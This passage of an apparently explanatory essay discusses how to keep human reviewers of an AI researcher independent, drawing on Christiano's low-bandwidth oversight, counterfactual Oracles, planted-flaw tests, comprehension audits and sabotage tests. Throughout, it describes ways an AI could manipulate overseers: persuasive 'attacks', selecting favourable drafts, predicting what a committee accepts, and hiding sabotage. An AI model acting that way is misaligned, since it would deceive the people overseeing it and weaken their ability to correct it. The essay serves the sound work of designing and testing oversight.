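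The programme can reduce this risk by sending the raw data along with the summary, or by having two people write summaries independently. Reviewers could also write down their questions before they read any of this material. But if both writers have worked with the AI for years, their summaries may leave out the same things.

The post's author admits these measures are hard to test, since nobody has a superhumanly persuasive AI to test them on. The best suggestion is to train a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker one that stands in for a person. But the author thinks the strong model would more likely than not find odd inputs that confuse the weaker model, and we would learn little from them about ordinary conversations with people.

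### Reviewers who never see the AI's words

In the strictest arrangement, reviewers get a model, a question about it and some computing time, and run their own test. They don't see the AI researcher's report or its data, and they compare their conclusions with the AI's only after writing them down.

In a similar method, which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call "hybridization", people and AI systems judge the same item separately, and a rule determines whose verdict is used. It improved accuracy slightly when Jain and colleagues tried it on fact-checking.

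Repeating research is expensive, so a programme would probably repeat only a random sample of ordinary results and the few findings that matter most to an overall safety assessment. The AI could still influence which question the insulated team studies. If it suggested measuring false statements, the team might measure them perfectly and never look at omissions. The team should therefore get a broad question, such as whether users can trust the model's answers.

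### Messages short enough to vet

Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of limit, in which a person sees only messages from a set small enough for others to vet beforehand. The idea comes from iterated amplification, a plan in which an overseer splits a hard problem into pieces and delegates them to AI assistants trained to act as the overseer would.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about "attacks", meaning messages that make an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Adding copies of the overseer doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one copy will convince the others. William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the first corrupted copy could also spread the attack to the others. Having more copies work on a problem increases the chance that one becomes corrupted.

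Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever they have time for in a session of 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer can look only at messages from a limited set, though they can pass on other information without looking at it.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10^8 (100 million) messages contains no attack, felt unsafe at 10^30, and was unsure where in between the danger would start. According to Saunders, this range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. Arbitrary combinations of words reach these numbers with far fewer words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible two-word phrases.

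Christiano's lower figure comes from an estimate of how many messages people could test. Someone who tests one every 30 seconds during working hours can test about 200,000 a year, so ten people could test two million. Christiano expects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by testing random messages. A year's work would then be equivalent to testing 20 million to two billion random messages, and 100 million is well within that range. Even at the most optimistic rate, the ten people would need about 5 × 10^20 years to test the equivalent of 10^30 random messages.

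Low-bandwidth oversight prevents overseers from using much of what they know. Christiano gives the example of someone who speaks French and English and can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If nobody may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and eventually the overseers may have to rely on a dictionary. Saunders points out that because the set of messages is finite, a table listing the overseer's response to each one could replace the overseer. Low-bandwidth oversight therefore can't do more than many copies of such a table could do together.

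Christiano thinks such a group could still do a lot. In one game, two debaters argue about what a picture shows by making simpler and simpler claims, and the judge may look at only one pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. The group might also learn to consult outside experts safely.

A research reviewer kept away from the AI would lose much of the tacit knowledge that makes their review useful. In the earlier honesty experiment, the question "Did the answers get shorter?" is short enough to vet, but a reviewer would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the whole experiment.

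Many short messages can also add up to a long one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses this problem for Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose a message is safe if it is one of only 32 possible answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two Oracles could each give half of the answer, since 32 × 32 = 1,024, but two halves that are safe separately could be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second Oracle.

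They also suggest a way to get useful advice from a very short answer. To find the most promising research project, people could ask an Oracle for just the name of one, fund it along with a randomly chosen project, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The Oracle never gets to argue for its choice, but people would have to wait a long time to find out whether it was good.

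### Rewarding the AI only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "counterfactual Oracle", which can give long answers but earns nothing for influencing the people who read them. Usually, people read its answer and its reward is zero whatever the answer is. Occasionally, and at random, nobody reads the answer. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

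I × S(F, o)

where o is the Oracle's answer, F is the real outcome and S measures accuracy. I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does. One suitable measure is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the Oracle gives its true expectation. A persuasive but wrong answer can't increase the reward, because whenever there is a reader to persuade, the reward is zero.

The Oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors react to published forecasts. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones.

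Christiano's version uses human judgment instead of an automated system. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people label a random subset of cases, chosen after the AI has answered. The AI can't predict which cases people will label, so if it behaves well on those, it should behave equally well on the rest. Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the AI's answer must not influence the labels. Insulated reviewers, who never see the AI researcher's conclusions, could provide these labels by judging a random sample of experiments from the raw data. Training would then reward the AI for reaching the same conclusions as the reviewers. MONA, by contrast, still rewards an AI for whatever its overseer approves of at the time.

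This only works for questions whose answers someone can find without the AI. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must be willing to test it in the cases where nobody reads the prediction. Nobody could run such a test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe to release.

Dai also lists problems that the method doesn't solve. One is that training may produce a system that pursues something other than its reward. A commenter adds that if several groups run their own Oracles, hiding one group's answer doesn't hide the others'. The Oracles could then learn to make predictions that influence one another's outcomes.

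A counterfactual Oracle has no incentive to influence its readers, but they may still adopt its mistakes, as people did with Glickman and Sharot's face-judging network.

### Insulated reviewers and AI reviewing tools

An insulated reviewer with many transcripts to read will be tempted to get help from another AI. That could bring back the shared blind spots that insulation was meant to avoid.

Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. When they had AI models review 60 of the papers, the scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviews of a given paper also resembled one another more than the human reviews did. This wasn't only because they summarised the paper in similar words, as the difference was even larger in the sections on weaknesses and questions. (These figures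 measure agreement on papers in general, so they can't replace the correlation between missed flaws in the formula above.)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

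But a programme that used no AI reviewers would lose useful criticism. In the same study, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those by each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human had raised. Newer models may well do better. A programme should therefore use AI reviewers too, but the insulated reviewers should see the AI's criticisms only after writing down their own verdicts.

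Choosing a model from a different company helps only partly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from different companies make partly independent mistakes when they review code, but share blind spots on anything rare in both models' training data. They also need a separate specification of what the code should do, because without one they can only check the code against itself.

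Baumann and colleagues warn that human reviewers who read AI reviews might also start to agree with one another too much. The NeurIPS 2026 conference has set up an experiment that could help show whether this happens. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, to use an AI model freely, or to get more structured AI help.

### Can insulated reviewers understand the research?

People who never talk to the AI may not understand its work well enough to judge it. This is probably the most serious objection to keeping some reviewers away from the AI, and it gets stronger as AI researchers invent more of their own concepts.

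For experiments, a fairly good reply is to have reviewers start from the data and write down a first verdict, then read the AI's explanation and write a second. If a reviewer changes their mind, they note which evidence changed it, so that someone else can check that evidence. After reading the explanation, the reviewer is no longer insulated from the AI on that subject, but the programme keeps both verdicts, including the one written beforehand.

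The reply is weaker for conceptual research. An argument about how a future AI might behave consists entirely of words, so a reviewer who can't read them has nothing to review. Insulated experts can still try to answer the same question themselves and compare conclusions. If these differ, the AI may have made a mistake or thought of something the experts missed, and someone has to read the argument to find out which.

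### Can the AI predict the committee?

An AI researcher may learn what a committee accepts without speaking to its members. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post by Bridgers and colleagues, argued that a committee of people is "a physical system that can be predicted". An AI that predicts the committee accurately could use the predicted verdict as feedback, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Steiner added that leaving control with a real committee exposes it to more manipulation.

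Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. If they were, people could check less but couldn't stop, because values change and an AI could behave differently once it is in use.

Steiner and Bridgers were discussing human values, but the same ability would be a problem in research review, because an AI that can predict which data will satisfy a committee can choose experiments likely to produce it. A programme can make this harder by drawing reviewers at random after the AI has submitted its work, and by hiding their past verdicts from the AI. It should also avoid training the AI on whether insulated reviewers accept its work, since that would teach it what gets past them. Training it on their labels, as in counterfactual oversight, is safer because they write them without seeing the AI's output. But if all the possible reviewers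 think alike, drawing them at random won't make their verdicts much harder to predict.

### Can a filter tell manipulation from argument?

A programme could instead let people read an AI's words, but have a trusted AI read them first and warn people about manipulation. Dai and Christiano disagreed about whether this could work.

Christiano had imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages first and tell people what effect the sender intends. Dai asked how such a system would handle an attacker whose AI has seemingly normal conversations about philosophy with Christiano, possibly for years, until Christiano adopts a certain view. A filter could predict what each person might naturally say and flag anything unusual, but then people who had honestly changed their minds would look manipulated. Dai feared that moral progress would come to depend on what the filters predicted.

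Christiano had in mind a filter that screens messages by their effect instead of by who sent them. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several natural replies each time and sends the one that most favours its view. An equally capable filter can identify which view each reply sent favours, and would soon detect that they all favour the same one.

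For example, suppose the AI sends the best of four drafts each time. If the drafts vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation more favourable than a typical draft. Over 25 replies, this adds up to about 26 standard deviations, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 10. The filter could easily detect this if it had typical drafts for comparison. But if the view is correct, honest replies would also tend to favour it. Christiano acknowledged that an equally capable filter may be unable to tell selected replies from honest ones, because it has no access to the drafts the attacker discarded. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on information that other people have but the reader and the filter lack.

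Dai was most worried about philosophical errors that neither the reader nor the filter could recognise. Christiano's main answer was that people could postpone hard moral questions until a safer time. But a research programme can't postpone its overall safety assessment if it wants to release the next AI.

But unlike the person in Dai's example, the programme runs the AI researcher, so it can ask for 20 reports on the same experiment and check whether the submitted one is unusually favourable. This would reveal an AI that picks its most persuasive draft, but training on reviewers' approval could make all 20 reports too favourable. To detect that, the programme would need reports on the same data by people, or by a model without that training.

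## Testing whether reviewers can still judge

Rotation and insulation both cost a programme money and deprive it of experience, so it needs to find out whether they work. Asking the reviewers is easy but unreliable. In the experiments on framing, people rarely noticed that a biased AI had influenced them, and programmers who left a hidden defect in their code were usually confident in the code.

A more basic problem is that noticing a missed flaw takes the same ability as finding it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI help also hides the loss, because the work still gets done while the AI is available to make up for what people no longer understand. The more reliable the AI is, the fewer failures there are to alert anyone.

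A programme therefore has to test its reviewers. It can plant flaws and count how many they catch, compare their verdicts with those of people who have had no contact with the AI, and check what they can do without AI help.

### What planted flaws cost

A tester can plant a flaw in a replicated study by changing one thing, such as deleting half the transcripts before the analysis. Reviewers receive the altered study along with their ordinary work. After they give a verdict, the tester tells them about the flaw and withdraws the study so that nobody builds on it. The test also needs studies known to be sound, because a reviewer could catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

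Suppose the programme wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen from p₁ in one period to p₂ in a later one. The number of planted flaws it needs in each period is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 70%, this gives 7.84 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or about 60. Smaller falls take far more:

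| Fall in catch rate | Planted flaws needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85.5% | 830 |

The last row is the loss after a single round in the ten-round calculation. A programme that planted 60 flaws per round would probably not detect the decline until about the sixth round, when the catch rate has fallen to 70%. By the end of that round, its reviewers would have accepted about 1.2 serious flaws. Fitting a trend to all the rounds would help somewhat.

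Reviewing 60 studies takes 30 working days if each one takes half a day. Ten reviewers could share the work at three days each, but the result would measure only the team's overall judgment, because six flaws per person are far too few to show whose judgment has declined.

Telling whether reviewers have become more lenient or less able also requires their false-alarm rate. Detecting a fall from 20% to 5%, as in the earlier example of a lenient reviewer, takes a little over 70 sound studies in each period. The flaws must be equally hard to find in both periods. The simplest way to ensure this is to prepare one large set of flaws at the start and draw from it at random each time.

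### False threats in airport baggage

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, using threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners more threats to find and feedback on how well they are doing, and lets their employer measure their performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot a false image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain.

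Screeners need the extra threats because people tend to miss rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when half did. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become less willing to report a target. But they looked at fewer objects in each image too, and making them more willing to report targets wouldn't fix that by itself.

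A reviewer working with a good AI researcher is in a similar position. If 10 of 1,000 results are flawed, adding 60 planted flaws raises the flawed share from 1% to 6.6%. This may usefully keep reviewers alert, but their score then measures how well they review while someone is planting flaws, and they might do worse if the planting stopped.

The American experience also shows that a programme can collect test results without learning much from them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that some airports had not sent their results to the national database as required, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

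Even good scores on planted images would not have guaranteed good security, because an alert screener can't spot a weapon that the machine fails to show. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker quoted the inspector general's findings from covert tests in September 2015. The tests had exposed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error.

A reviewer can't object to failed runs that the AI researcher left out of the data. A programme should therefore plant some flaws early in the research, such as in the code that runs an experiment, and check whether anyone catches them before the overall safety assessment.

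### Agreement with insulated reviewers

Comparing reviewers who work with the AI to colleagues who are kept away from it helps separate a decline in judgment from an increase in difficulty. Suppose both groups start by catching 90% of planted flaws. Later, the reviewers who work with the AI catch 70% and the others catch 85%. If the groups were similar to begin with, harder research may explain five points of the first group's 20-point drop, and contact with the AI is the most likely explanation for the other 15.

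The groups can also be compared on real results, where nobody knows which ones are flawed. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because when flaws are rare, even a reviewer who accepts everything will agree with a careful one most of the time. It is more useful to count and investigate the results that only the insulated reviewers flagged, and see how often those reviewers were right.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

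Reviewers with AI help may catch most planted flaws because the AI finds them. An unaided check removes that help. Lin and colleagues propose that such checks should establish whether people are above a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding they need to oversee AI in a particular job. It consists of three abilities:

- verifying an AI's output instead of accepting it because it sounds plausible
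- reconstructing the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and passing the decision to someone else

Strength in one of the three cannot make up for weakness in another. A reviewer who scored 95, 95 and 20 on tests of them would average 70 but still be unfit for the job.

Lin and colleagues suggest testing software engineers by having them diagnose planted bugs and explain which conditions a program relies on, and testing doctors by having them review patient charts that contain planted errors. The equivalent for someone reviewing an AI researcher's work might be to take raw data from an experiment and work out, alone, what else could explain the result.

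Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold. Theirs is a position paper with no data of its own, and it gives no way to calculate the threshold. If they are right, waiting for a statistically significant decline could be dangerous. If the decline is gradual, the programme has to choose a threshold, much like setting the pass mark in an exam.

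### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum standard into a procedure that can stop a project. Outside auditors first learn about the company's systems from inside it, then follow its research and choose a "contribution" to audit, such as an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, so the audit covers people who act as reviewers.

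The auditors choose some contributions for their importance and others because there are signs that nobody looked at them closely. They should also choose some at random to track trends. They study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit, then schedule a meeting soon enough that the team doesn't have time to learn what it should already know.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work. The standard depends on the subject:

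| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, and the research process | Deep understanding |
| Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Why the AI model itself behaves as it does | No more than the field generally understands |

At least one team member must be able to answer questions on each important point. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no punishment, because punishment would encourage them to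 hide what they don't know.

In an invented example, a team has built software that ranks trained models and automatically forwards the best one. The team lead explains the design well and says the software excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in those runs' missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore rank first because of scores for tests that it never completed. The team fails the audit, although it had reviewed every code change and all its automated tests had passed.

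Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance. The method is therefore suited to finding a widespread loss of understanding. Even if all 17 audits passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

Nobody has tried the procedure at an AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff. They admit that the grading rules are immature, and that auditors who depend on a company's cooperation may hesitate to fail it. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, it couldn't show whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them.

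### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for code with detectable AI involvement and 46% for other code. These figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk, whose code gets much less human review.

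Most of this fall comes from code changes getting longer, though some of it could mean that reviewers are paying less attention. For changes without detected AI use, the figures work out to a fall of roughly a quarter in comments per reviewed change, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026. Reviewers still looked at a little under 80% of those changes, nearly the same share as before. Better code or automated reviewers might also explain some of the drop in comments.

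Bodkin and colleagues treat comment rates as a hint about where to audit, since a stable rate doesn't prove that anyone understands the code. They also note that their methods miss much AI use and that public projects differ from research inside AI companies.

### Accountability and video explanations

An audit might improve people's work before it finds anything wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on such advice uncritically. But this may be because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling a careless reviewer that an audit is possible might achieve less.

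What people are accountable for also matters. Lin and colleagues expect checks of understanding to become box-ticking if a company rewards speed. A programme that counted only the flaws its reviewers caught would encourage them to object to everything.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to require evidence that authors understand their papers. It worries that AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes this and its other new rules as experiments. *Author Video Instructions* asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk but must give it themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

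A video is a weaker test than an audit because nobody asks questions. The team lead in the ranking example would have recorded a convincing one. Authors can also rehearse an explanation that AI wrote for them. But videos take little enough time that a conference can require them from everyone. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, though reviewers don't have to watch them. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

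### Sabotage tests and missed defects

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of a company's whole system of oversight. In the first, the company tells an AI to sabotage research in a copy of its normal working environment, for example by manipulating results, and measures how many attempts its oversight catches. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the proposal emphasises automated oversight, but human reviewers could take part too. They would then face flaws that an AI had tried to hide, which may be harder to find than a tester's deliberate mistakes. The test doesn't show whether the AI would sabotage anything without being told to.

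The second is a study of defects that come to light later. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs. It records what kind of human review each received, how much AI helped with the review, and when anyone found a defect. The advantage is that the flaws are real. Chan and colleagues caution that experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that some defects emerge only long after publication.

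The results can also be misleading if later checks get worse. Suppose reviewers accept 1,000 results, of which 50 are flawed, and later checks find half of the flaws. The recorded defect rate is 2.5%. If the number of flaws doubles to 100 but later checks find only a fifth of them, the recorded rate falls to 2% and the programme appears to be improving.

### Are planted flaws the right flaws?

Testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about. Airport security has a similar problem. HSToday reports that one of the TSA's two covert-testing offices chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment. GAO found limited assurance that the office was testing for the most likely threats.

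A research programme can choose its flaws more carefully. In the earlier example, Mei's score on a general test rose while she got worse at catching the flaws that the AI had missed. Testers could therefore show each planted flaw to a separate copy of the AI researcher and keep only those it overlooks. If it overlooks one in ten, they would have to prepare 600 flaws to get 60. Real defects that emerged late would also be a good source. Testers should also keep some kinds of flaw out of all training and feedback. If reviewers improve on the familiar kinds but not on these, they have probably learned to do well on the test rather than to judge research better.

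Even a test made only of known flaws should detect some kinds of decline. A reviewer who has stopped checking, or has forgotten how to read the code, will probably miss both familiar and unfamiliar flaws. It is more worrying if reviewers adopt the AI's framing, because the test could miss that. A reviewer might still find every bug but no longer question the AI's definition of deception, and testers who share that definition won't think to plant a flaw in it.

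### Understanding a result without judging it

A reviewer may explain an experiment perfectly and still be wrong to accept it. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example in which a benchmark score swings by six points. An engineer reruns the test with a different random seed on a different machine, gets a normal score and reports only that one. When asked, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, because the engineer understands what happened and the mistake is one of scientific judgment.

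Bodkin and colleagues draw this line to get a clear measure of lost understanding and to encourage honesty. But a reviewer's job is to judge whether the first result should count, so passing a comprehension audit can't be enough to qualify someone.

People can also mistake familiarity with the AI's explanation for understanding. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding" in science done with AI, and argues that tests of understanding should fit what the understanding is for. An examiner could ask reviewers for the best rival explanation of a result, or for evidence that would change their mind. In the honesty experiment where the model's answers got shorter, a reviewer might explain the training method well but fail to mention length as a possible explanation for the result.

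### Questions without an answer key

Nobody knows the right answer to the hardest questions, such as whether tests on today's models will apply to a much more capable one. Testers therefore can't measure how often reviewers catch wrong conclusions on these questions, but they can still plant errors in the reasoning. For instance, they could alter a safety assessment so that it treats ten studies by copies of one model as ten independent studies, which is a mistake whatever the true risk is.

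They can also test whether framing changes the verdict. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, could read the earlier report of no deception in 500 runs, while the other half read an equally true version giving an upper limit of 0.6%. If 80% of the first group accepted the model as honest and only 50% of the second did, the wording would be affecting the decision. Detecting a difference that large takes about 36 reviewers in each group, which may be more than a programme has. The programme could instead spread the test over several studies, showing each reviewer only one version of each.

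Reviewers who give the same verdict on both versions could still be wrong about both. These tests also wouldn't reveal a risk that everyone has overlooked. To look for such risks, a programme could ask insulated reviewers to list what might go wrong before they read the assessment, then check whether the assessment covers everything on their lists. However, the insulated reviewers may have overlooked the same risk.
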